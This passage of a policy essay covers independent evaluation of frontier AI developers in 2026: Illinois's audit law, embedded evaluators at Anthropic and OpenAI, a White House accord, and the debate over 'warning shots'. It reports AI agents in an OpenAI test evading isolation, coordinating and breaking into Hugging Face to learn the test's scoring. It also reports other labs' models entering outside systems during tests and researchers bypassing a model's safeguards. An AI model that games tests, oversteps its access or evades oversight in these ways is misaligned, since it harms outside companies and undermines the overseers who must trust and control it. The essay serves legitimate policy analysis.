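The two companies' support weakened the usual opposition from a small, well-organised industry. In this respect SB 315 resembles the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which aviation companies wanted, but only partly, because other parts of the AI industry fought the audit requirement. A coalition of start-ups said the requirement would burden small companies and break the agreement that the three states would follow the same framework. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that auditors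 would have to make very subjective judgements without national standards.

The audits survived, but their final terms were negotiated. Moore (2026), in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*, describes private discussions with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists at the state capitol. The Senate's Republican leader complained that the first version would let a next-door neighbour serve as an auditor. Amendments set qualifications for auditors, added rules to protect company secrets and delayed the audits until 2028. The changes drew on requests from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency.

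### How independent the auditors will be

The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Its audit terms improve on the usual practice of late 2025, but unevenly:

| Test | Typical outside test, late 2025 | Illinois audit, from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Developer decides whom to invite | Developer chooses, but neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
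| Payment | Varies; developers fund some evaluators | Developer may pay, but the fee can't depend on the result |
| Access | Usually the same as the public's | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents |
| Publication | Depends on a private contract | Developer must publish the report within 30 days, with explained redactions |
| Termination | Developer need not invite the evaluator again | Developer must hire an auditor every year, but can change auditor |
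| Duty to act | None | No duty to follow recommendations, but violations can bring fines |

The biggest improvement is in access. A covered developer can no longer refuse access to all auditors, although it can make them read documents on its premises and stop them from taking notes. It also can't suppress the report. But it makes the first decision about what to redact, and the Act guarantees even the attorney general only a redacted copy.

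Developers still pay their own auditors. The ban on financial interests would exclude an auditor who owned the developer's shares, but not one who hopes to be rehired next year. Illinois has not created a body to inspect the auditors. It tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but TechNet was right that frontier AI safety has few settled standards.

The audit is also narrow. Auditors assess a company's internal controls and check whether it has met the Act's requirements, which include writing a safety framework and following it. They don't decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Wisor told Dougherty that a company could do everything in its framework and still release something risky. Suppose Alder commits in its framework to testing whether a model can help with cyberattacks but leaves the release decision to its chief executive. Alder could run the test,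 get an alarming result, release the model and still pass that part of the audit.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, the maximum first fine is 0.2% of annual revenue. Developers may worry more about an embarrassing public report.

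Despite these weaknesses, making audits compulsory matters a great deal. Illinois could later assign auditors itself, as Gujarat does, or pay them from a common fund, without first having to persuade developers to accept audits. But it might also leave the current terms unchanged for decades. Jonathan Iwry, an AI researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, told Schweikert that modest standards could "get locked in as the long-term norm".

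SB 315 is the best evidence from AI against the strong claim. A legislature required powerful companies to admit outside auditors before any AI disaster on the scale that the law is meant to prevent. However, Didech's examples show that AI had already done some harm, and the law lets each company choose its auditor. SB 315 is therefore good evidence that auditing can become compulsory before such a disaster, but weaker evidence that auditors can become structurally independent by then.

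### Whether earlier alarms were the crisis

Someone who thinks a crisis is necessary can reply that AI had already been through one, spread over several years. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, prominent researchers publicly warned that AI could cause human extinction. The White House commitments and the first testing institutes followed within months. Later, families sued chatbot companies after teenagers killed themselves, and criminals used AI models in cyberattacks. By the time Illinois voted, Anthropic had said that Mythos was too dangerous to release.

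People died in some of these events, so it is reasonable to call them disasters or scandals. The politics of auditing also changed in a way that fits the theory. Newsom vetoed compulsory audits in 2024, and two years later another state's legislature passed a similar requirement with hardly any opposition. Growing alarm was probably part of the reason.

An Illinois bill that had reached a Senate subcommittee in February 2026 already included outside audits, according to LegiList's *SB 3261*, so the idea didn't come from later events. That doesn't settle whether independent evaluation needs a crisis first, because reformers in drugs and aviation also had proposals ready before the disasters that helped them pass.

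The provisions Illinois left out of SB 315 are more informative. The February bill combined rules for frontier models with protections for children who use chatbots. Didech had a similar bill in the House, and Edly-Allen had sponsored a Senate version of it. After negotiations identified "recommendations and red lines", she switched to SB 315, which had no child protection requirements. If scandals over children had driven the audit law, those protections would probably have been the hardest part to drop. Instead, legislators kept the audits, which concern catastrophes that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. This isn't conclusive, because SB 315 was one of eight AI bills in a Senate package and the others could have dealt with more familiar harms.

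People at the time also gave reasons for the bill other than the shooting and the attack on the water utility. Legislators complained that Congress had failed to act, and they had two recent state laws to copy. The leading developers wanted the states to adopt matching rules. The bill might therefore have passed without either incident, though perhaps not by 110 votes to 0.

If expert warnings counted as a crisis, the strong claim would hold, but only because it would again be true by definition, since alarm also came before the Asilomar rules and Britain's embryology authority. There would also be no reason to wait for a crisis, because experts can warn about what a technology might do before it has hurt anyone.

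## What changed in AI evaluation after the incidents of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026, two weeks after Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois audit law, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. People who worried about AI could now point to an actual event as well as predictions. Within ten weeks, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and six companies had signed a White House accord that included outside audits. The companies have kept these promises unevenly, and the incident was not their only reason for making them.

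### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In early July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Many of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Three outside investigators, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks often started looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked, even though they wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

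Amodei (2026) observes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The attackers did get into a real company's systems, but this was a near miss compared with what might have happened.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the main model involved was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. Outsiders had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo hoped to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it had an interest in this conclusion. But the point about timing is hard to dispute, since testing the model a company sells provides little information about a different model used only internally.

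Other developers had similar cases. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped from test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had been reckless but had not tried to hide what they did. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

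### The outside investigation at OpenAI

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, METR published a proposal for how independent researchers could investigate incidents like this one, and reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day. Two METR staff members, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, worked at OpenAI's offices with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

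OpenAI first invited Wijk and colleagues for two days. They worked from about 285 transcripts of agents' activity that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice in August, for six days in all, and gave them about 1,300 transcripts. They say the extra visits led them to expand and revise their report significantly. Until they published it on 26 August, people had believed that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

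OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the outside investigators back, but it could have refused, and it kept control of the scope. The agreement listed seven questions, including one OpenAI had added about whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. It left out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the breach had gone and whether the company's planned fixes were any good. The period under investigation ended on 13 July, although the agents' compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after that date. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but not how well OpenAI had managed them.

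The investigators worked on METR's usual terms, taking no fee but using free computing credits worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It also limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, down from more than 100 in a private version. The investigators said that, apart from this limit and any removals they noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

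In an unusually frank footnote, Wijk and colleagues acknowledge a subtler pressure. METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and they worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. This is roughly Birch's position in the earlier example.

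The investigators also depended on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model to analyse most of the material, because there was far too much for three people to read. About 5% of the agents in the incident had been running on the same model. The investigators caught it making errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Better contract terms would not have prevented this problem.

### What the companies promised in September

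Amodei's essay gave two reasons for slowing AI development. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

The essay proposed three steps, starting with embedded evaluators at each company. They would have employee-like access, check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, and Amodei called on governments to require other frontier developers to do the same.

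Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly supported embedding outside organisations, and the AI Evaluator Forum linked to their statements in its open letter on 18 September.

The letter's signatories, who included the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, wanted to define what the promise meant before companies did so themselves. Besides the terms on pay, access and editorial control, they asked developers to use several evaluation organisations, let evaluators talk to staff one-on-one and to the board directly, and protect evaluators from retaliatory lawsuits. They could respond within days partly because the forum had already done much of the drafting in AEF-1, its standard for outside evaluations,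 which METR and others had begun to use by then.

On 29 September, Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) adds that the signatories left open the possibility of making it law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised the terms more critically as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

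On the same day, opponents in the Senate blocked an AI bill, so the companies left Washington having made a promise but with no new legal duty.

The accord's promise of outside audits now has a deadline. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported on 6 December that the companies would hire external auditors by 31 December and had set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The deadline makes it easier to notice if a company does nothing, but a company could meet it by hiring almost anyone, and whoever it hires may not really be an auditor. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent external "auditors or evaluators", who can do very different jobs. Cotra's objection that auditing is premature applies here too.

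### What Anthropic delivered

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR staff had begun working with employee-like access. They received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Boero (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, although it can require some redactions.

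METR was already working at Anthropic before the pledge. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed Anthropic's staff about 15 times and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

This access soon produced findings critical of Anthropic. In October, METR reviewed the company's risk report and considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed, as of July, a low risk of catastrophe through misaligned behaviour. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR had also seen examples that Anthropic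 left out of the public version, which suggested that the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence implied.

METR published two more documents on 5 November. In one, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this figure and would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Scores on Anthropic's own combined benchmark had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The same calculation gave 1.4 when METR included models from all developers.

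The other document was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

The reports also showed that Anthropic's public and private statements differed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Anthropic's public statement was not false, but METR suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". Anyone outside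 the company would have needed to read both versions to make this criticism.

METR disclosed, though, that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern if faster progress is the danger. METR responded with a table listing the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to trust its judgement about evidence they cannot see. In August, METR had spent only a few days at OpenAI with narrower access, yet the public got much more of the evidence.

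Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that rules for accountants would generally forbid someone from auditing people they had lived with or dated.

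Gyges wrote this before METR published its autumn reports, which make the charge of cosiness harder to sustain. An evaluator that just wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's risk report "far from adequate". The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Accenture is an odd choice by the standards of the open letter, whose signatories wanted to exclude evaluators that have other significant business with the company they evaluate. In December 2025, Accenture and Anthropic announced a large partnership to sell Anthropic's AI to businesses.

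### What OpenAI delivered

On 16 November, OpenAI named four outside assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models.

The published terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot, starting in early December, to review OpenAI's tests for misbehaviour such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not "employee-like". OpenAI approves individual staff members and decides on requests for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This seems a serious omission, because such a model was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

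The terms have some strengths. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. It can publicly list what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report, and Transluce can complain to the committee directly. The people who oversee OpenAI's executives should therefore see even the findings those executives dislike.

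Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they will study whether models try to undermine human control at any stage, from training to use inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it may not ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unflattering. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

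Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo researcher that managers ignored a warning about a model. If no document records the warning, OpenAI can decline to confirm it. Apollo could then say publicly that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, but not what the engineer had said. The rule protects OpenAI from having rumours published as findings, but evaluators often need to talk to staff because nobody has written the problem down.

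Critics focused on these conversations. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet, and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

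OpenAI has also reportedly dismissed researchers whom it accused of sharing information with METR. The accusation isn't proof of wrongdoing, and any company may dismiss people for disclosing real trade secrets. But if the information concerned safety, the dismissals would give other employees a reason to avoid evaluators, whatever the contracts allow, and that would make promised access much less useful.

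Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. METR's planned work is closer to what Altman promised. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, and will set its own priorities within that run.

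Mowshowitz welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to start them, but concludes that they do not meet the commitment Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention that commitment. The pilots can fulfil the accord and still fall short of the commitment, because the accord's terms are weaker. OpenAI may still honour the commitment. Transluce expects broader access for a follow-up early in 2027, although it and OpenAI have not settled the details.

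### The new arrangements on the six tests

| Test | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's pilots | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | Anthropic chose METR | OpenAI chose the assessors and approves Transluce's staff | Each company hires its own auditor |
| Payment | No fee; Anthropic provides free use of its models | No fee for Transluce; OpenAI covers computing costs | The company hires the auditor, so it presumably pays |
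| Access | Employee-like for six people | Limited to agreed topics; OpenAI decides on requests for more | Depends on the company's consent |
| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require redactions | Transluce controls its text, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal models | No legal right to publish |
| Termination | Ongoing, but Anthropic can withdraw access | Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks and Apollo's four months | A company can withdraw without legal penalty |
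| Duty to act | None | None, though a board committee sees Transluce's full findings | No legal duty; board reviews due in January |

Anthropic's arrangement is the strongest of the three, mainly because of METR's access. That access is a large improvement on late 2025, when most outsiders saw little more than the public did. METR also refuses fees, which removes a source of dependence that the Illinois audits will leave in place. It can afford to do so because its donors committed around $71 million in the six months to mid-August.

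None of the arrangements passes the tests on choice, termination or the duty to act. These are the terms that protect an evaluator when relations with the company go bad. Nobody yet knows how Anthropic or OpenAI would treat an embedded evaluator that advised against a profitable launch.

It isn't clear that every company should have to obey its evaluators. METR is very uncertain about many of its estimates, and a wrong warning could delay a useful product. But requiring companies to answer evaluators in writing, as the Secretary of Transportation must answer the NTSB, would be a small burden. Guaranteeing that an evaluator could continue its work for a fixed period, whatever it published, would be a larger burden but would do more for independence.

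### The case that the incident caused the change

The timing suggests that the incident mattered. METR's July proposal responded directly to it, and the August investigation would not have happened without it. According to NPR, Altman made his September promise after details of the attack had unsettled people in the field. Amodei said the incident was one of two things that had changed his mind.

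METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, described dozens of cases of agents defying their developers. The evaluators and their main ideas already existed by then, but the round of pledges came only after agents had attacked a well-known company, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

If the attack led companies to make their voluntary promises, a near miss was enough to produce them. Japan didn't move its nuclear regulator until after a meltdown, but the AI promises required the agreement of only a few chief executives, who understood the technology well enough to imagine what a more capable group of agents could do. A law needs the support of many legislators, most of whom may find it harder to be alarmed by something that did little damage. On 29 September, companies signed an accord while a bill failed to advance in the Senate, which is consistent with this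 explanation, though one day's events can't establish it.

### The other causes

Crediting the incident is difficult mainly because AI progress accelerated at about the same time. Amodei listed this first, and Cotra mentions both the incident and the acceleration when explaining why researchers and leaders wanted to slow down. METR's later estimate suggests that the acceleration at Anthropic was real.

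METR's work at each company helps separate the causes. At OpenAI, METR investigated the incident, but it spent its eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up research. Anthropic might well have invited METR to do that even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. The evidence isn't decisive, since METR arrived at Anthropic three weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, and the incident may have made Anthropic more willing.

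Rivalry probably played a part as well. Mowshowitz describes Altman's pledge as a response to Anthropic's, which is what Amodei's idea of a race to the top would predict. The autumn also showed the idea's limits, because a competitor can gain most of the publicity from a promise before anyone can check how well it has kept it. OpenAI soon matched the headline promise, but two months later its actual terms were much weaker. Outside researchers noticed the difference, and OpenAI may improve its terms because of their criticism.

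### The case that earlier norms made it possible

The embedded evaluation introduced in September had precedents from months before the attack on Hugging Face. For the *Frontier Risk Report*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wrote each company a private report, and the companies approved which secrets it could disclose. The *Frontier Risk Report* also drew on an exercise in which evaluators had worked inside a developer to test its defences.

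OpenAI could sign an agreement only eight days after its disclosure because earlier work had left METR with trained staff, standard terms on pay and disclosure, and a list of questions to ask. Six of the seven questions in the OpenAI investigation closely resembled those in METR's proposal. Without a group like METR, OpenAI might have relied entirely on security firms such as CrowdStrike, which it also hired. Those firms know a great deal about break-ins but have less experience working out why an AI model behaved as it did.

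This account is compatible with the one that credits the incident. In Kingdon's terms, the incident helped to open a policy window, and the evaluators had a proposal ready. But this account counts against a version of the crisis theory in which early voluntary work achieves nothing, and against the hope that early norms would have been enough without any alarm. METR had good access to several companies by spring, but the companies still approved each disclosure, and METR's access ended with each exercise.

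My best guess is that the incident made the changes happen sooner and led more companies to make promises, while the evaluators' earlier work did more to determine their content. Anthropic would probably have moved in this direction anyway because of the acceleration. OpenAI's case is harder to judge because its pledge followed both an embarrassing failure of its own and a public challenge from its main rival.

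### The case that structural independence has not arrived

Some of the disagreement about causes may be premature. If independence means terms that a company cannot withdraw when it dislikes the results, the events of 2026 haven't produced it, so they can't show whether it takes a crisis. Someone who thinks a crisis is necessary could say that a near miss brought only revocable promises and that firmer terms will take a disaster. An advocate of early norms could say that voluntary access is deepening each year and that a law can later make it permanent. Amodei's November proposal for legislation, which would include embedded evaluators, is an attempt to do that.

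This reading is based on the written terms, so it doesn't depend on guesses about what would have happened without the attack. It is also the easiest to test. Transluce's pilot should finish in January, and Apollo's should last a few months. OpenAI will then have read their findings. If the findings are bad and OpenAI still gives both groups the broader access that Altman promised, the voluntary approach will look stronger than it does from the contracts alone.

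## Whether an AI crisis would come in time and be put to good use

After a boiler explosion killed one man, the boiler owners of Mannheim knew what had exploded and why, and they had time to start inspecting other boilers. Some writers on AI doubt that people could learn as much from the first serious AI failure. If they are right, relying on a crisis would be a mistake even if crises have usually driven reform.

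### Why a crisis might teach too little

The first failure might be too large for governments to learn from. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* (2026), a LessWrong post by writers who want to halt frontier AI development, considers a pandemic started with AI's help. A severe one could leave governments with little capacity for anything else while developers kept working. The writers also expect an AI system smarter than all humans to kill everyone, which would leave nobody to investigate. Most of the disasters people discuss are smaller. Governments could still learn from the takeover of the internet that Amodei fears, for example. The argument about size is therefore strongest for people who think that the worst outcomes are likely and that nothing smaller would come first.

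The cause might also be unclear. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from. After an AI-assisted pandemic, investigators would have to find the origin and then show that AI made a real difference. The AI company might have kept the relevant conversations only if its safeguards flagged them, and safeguards that failed to stop the misuse could easily have failed to flag it too. A careful attacker would split the work across several accounts and models.

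Even the developer may not notice a failure. Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) points out that Anthropic's models had broken into outside companies months before Anthropic found out. The company learned of the break-ins only when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check its own records.

The last worry is time. A reform prompted by a crisis protects people from a later danger only if

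date of crisis + time to pass the reform + time for it to take effect < date of the later danger.

The 1938 drug law passed eight months after the elixir deaths, and the law creating the FAA passed 26 months after the Grand Canyon collision. Carrying out a law takes more time. Illinois's first AI audits will come about 18 months after the governor's signature. Suppose a serious AI accident happened in January 2027. If Congress acted as fast as it did in 1938 and the new checks took as long to begin as the Illinois audits, they would start in March 2029.

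That would be too late on some recent forecasts. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in November 2026, reported that all its authors expected AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers slowed down substantially. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil disagreed in a debate hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same month. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040, which would leave time to pass a bad law and replace it. But Erdil also gave about a 20% chance that AI improving AI would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. That chance of being too late is a reason not to wait, although such systems would not necessarily cause a disaster when they arrived.

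### The case for learning from small failures first

*Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post written before the summer's incidents, gives several reasons to expect small failures before large ones. Developers keep retraining and replacing their models, so a model with aims of its own might make a clumsy early attempt to gain power before its replacement arrived. Models are also excellent at some tasks and poor at others, which makes it more plausible that one would overestimate its abilities and fail in public. If AI progress stalls for a while, there will be more time for visible failures. The post argues that such warnings are more likely than early writers on AI safety assumed, but doesn't claim that they are likely.

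Small failures can also show what rules need to cover. Before July 2026, a legislator drafting a testing law might well have required outsiders to test finished models shortly before release. That law would not have covered the internal prototype behind the Hugging Face attack. By the time of the attack, developers and evaluators might also have built their routines around pre-release testing and resisted changing them.

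Amodei makes a similar argument about slowing AI development. He writes that models in 2023 were too weak to act coherently or deceive people to any significant degree, so looking for these dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". In an earlier statement quoted in *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, he wanted stronger evidence of concrete danger, and enough detail to write rules, before supporting much tougher action. By September he had seen enough to call for governments to require embedded evaluators.

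This is a better reason to delay writing particular tests into law than to delay settling the terms on which evaluators work. Small failures are also useful only if people recognise them and respond.

### The debate over warning shots

Writers on AI safety call an early failure that alerts people to a larger danger a "warning shot". In *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, Soares (2022), who then led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that governments would respond to one. Soares had advised people worried about AI to treat pandemic policy as "a practice-run". COVID-19 had killed millions, yet governments still funded research that could make viruses more dangerous, even though no large industry backed it. Soares argued that AI regulation would face much richer opponents and that the argument for expecting a catastrophe would be harder to follow.

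Commenters replied that governments had acted forcefully after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and had dealt with the Y2K computer bug before it did much harm. One argued that the response to a threat depends on details such as how suddenly the harm comes, whether it could affect decision-makers personally and what options already exist. A defender of Soares answered that AI would require governments to do better than they ever had.

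Another commenter said campaigners normally allow 6 to 10 years to win major legislation, so the slow response to COVID-19 did not prove that governments were hopeless. This is a fair defence of governments, but it is not reassuring if they may have less time than that to respond to AI.

People may also disagree about whether a warning has happened at all. In a comment on *The Myth of AI Warning Shots as Cavalry*, a reader quotes the writer Gwern, who responded to the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 by writing that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Since nothing terrible has happened, someone else can always call the same event a minor bug. The post's author similarly reports finding ChatGPT alarming because of years spent thinking about what a talking computer would mean.

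One remedy is to decide in advance what would count as a convincing warning. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests catching a model subverting security in a way that only an attempt to escape could explain, since this would show that the model was both skilled and misaligned. The Hugging Face attack came close, but the agents were mainly seeking a test's scoring method, so a sceptic can still call it elaborate cheating.

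The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had already published a scale of five warning levels for loss of control over AI, numbered 0 to 4. Level 1 covers signs seen only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), the institute placed three of the summer's incidents at Level 2. People can dispute the rating, but the institute did not design the scale to fit these incidents.

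*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* lists the conditions a warning must meet to produce an effective response. Leaving out whether the event was likely to happen, since it did, the Hugging Face attack has a mixed record on them:

| Condition | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Early enough to act on | Probably, unless the shortest forecasts are right |
| Makes a strong impression | Yes among AI researchers; less clearly among the public, since nobody was hurt |
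| Sudden | Yes, the attack took days |
| Unexpected | Partly; METR had already documented dozens of smaller cases |
| Clearly due to AI | Yes, OpenAI confirmed it |
| Turns people against faster AI development | For some, including Amodei; others feared losing ground to China |
| A response is ready | Evaluators had one; Congress had no agreed bill |

### Which predictions 2026 bears out

The prediction that small failures would come first seems right so far, as does Gwern's prediction that people would argue about what they meant. Eight days after OpenAI's disclosure, the law professor Kate Klonick complained in Lawfare that OpenAI had presented the failure as proof of how capable its models were, writing that "the apology doubles as an advertisement." If a company gives the public account of its own accident, people may learn that its models are impressive rather than that its controls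 were poor.

Soares's prediction about governments has held up fairly well in Congress. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Fortune, 2026) reports that before the attack, some experts thought only a "Three Mile Island for AI" would force policymakers to act. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, members of the House unveiled a bill that would let the government shut down risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). At a Senate hearing on 30 September, senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would give China the lead, and Altman declined an invitation to testify (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Federal law had not changed by early December.

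Companies moved sooner. One commenter on Soares's post suggested in 2022 that a warning might lead AI companies to focus on safety or slow down without any change in policy, and the September pledges were a version of this. Another commenter reported that a prediction market put the chance of a prominent event making mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028 at only 7%, which now looks much too low.

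Soares was less right if he meant that governments would do nothing. The Trump administration took drastic action against an AI company in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack became public. That action gave the government more control over AI but did not give the public an independent evaluator.

### The forced withdrawal of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for trusted partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to either version. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both off for everyone, as it explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

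Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Amazon's chief executive reportedly passed the findings to the Treasury secretary. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies its computing power, but Rasser also counts it as a competitor.

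The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the bypass was, as Rozenshtein (2026) describes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that it could make a cyber weapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic called the flaws minor and later reported that all eight other models it tried, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same attack code.

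The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time.

### Who evaluated the risk, and who could check

Amazon found the problem, and Anthropic, which was losing customers every day, judged it harmless. The government's assessment is the hardest to determine. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

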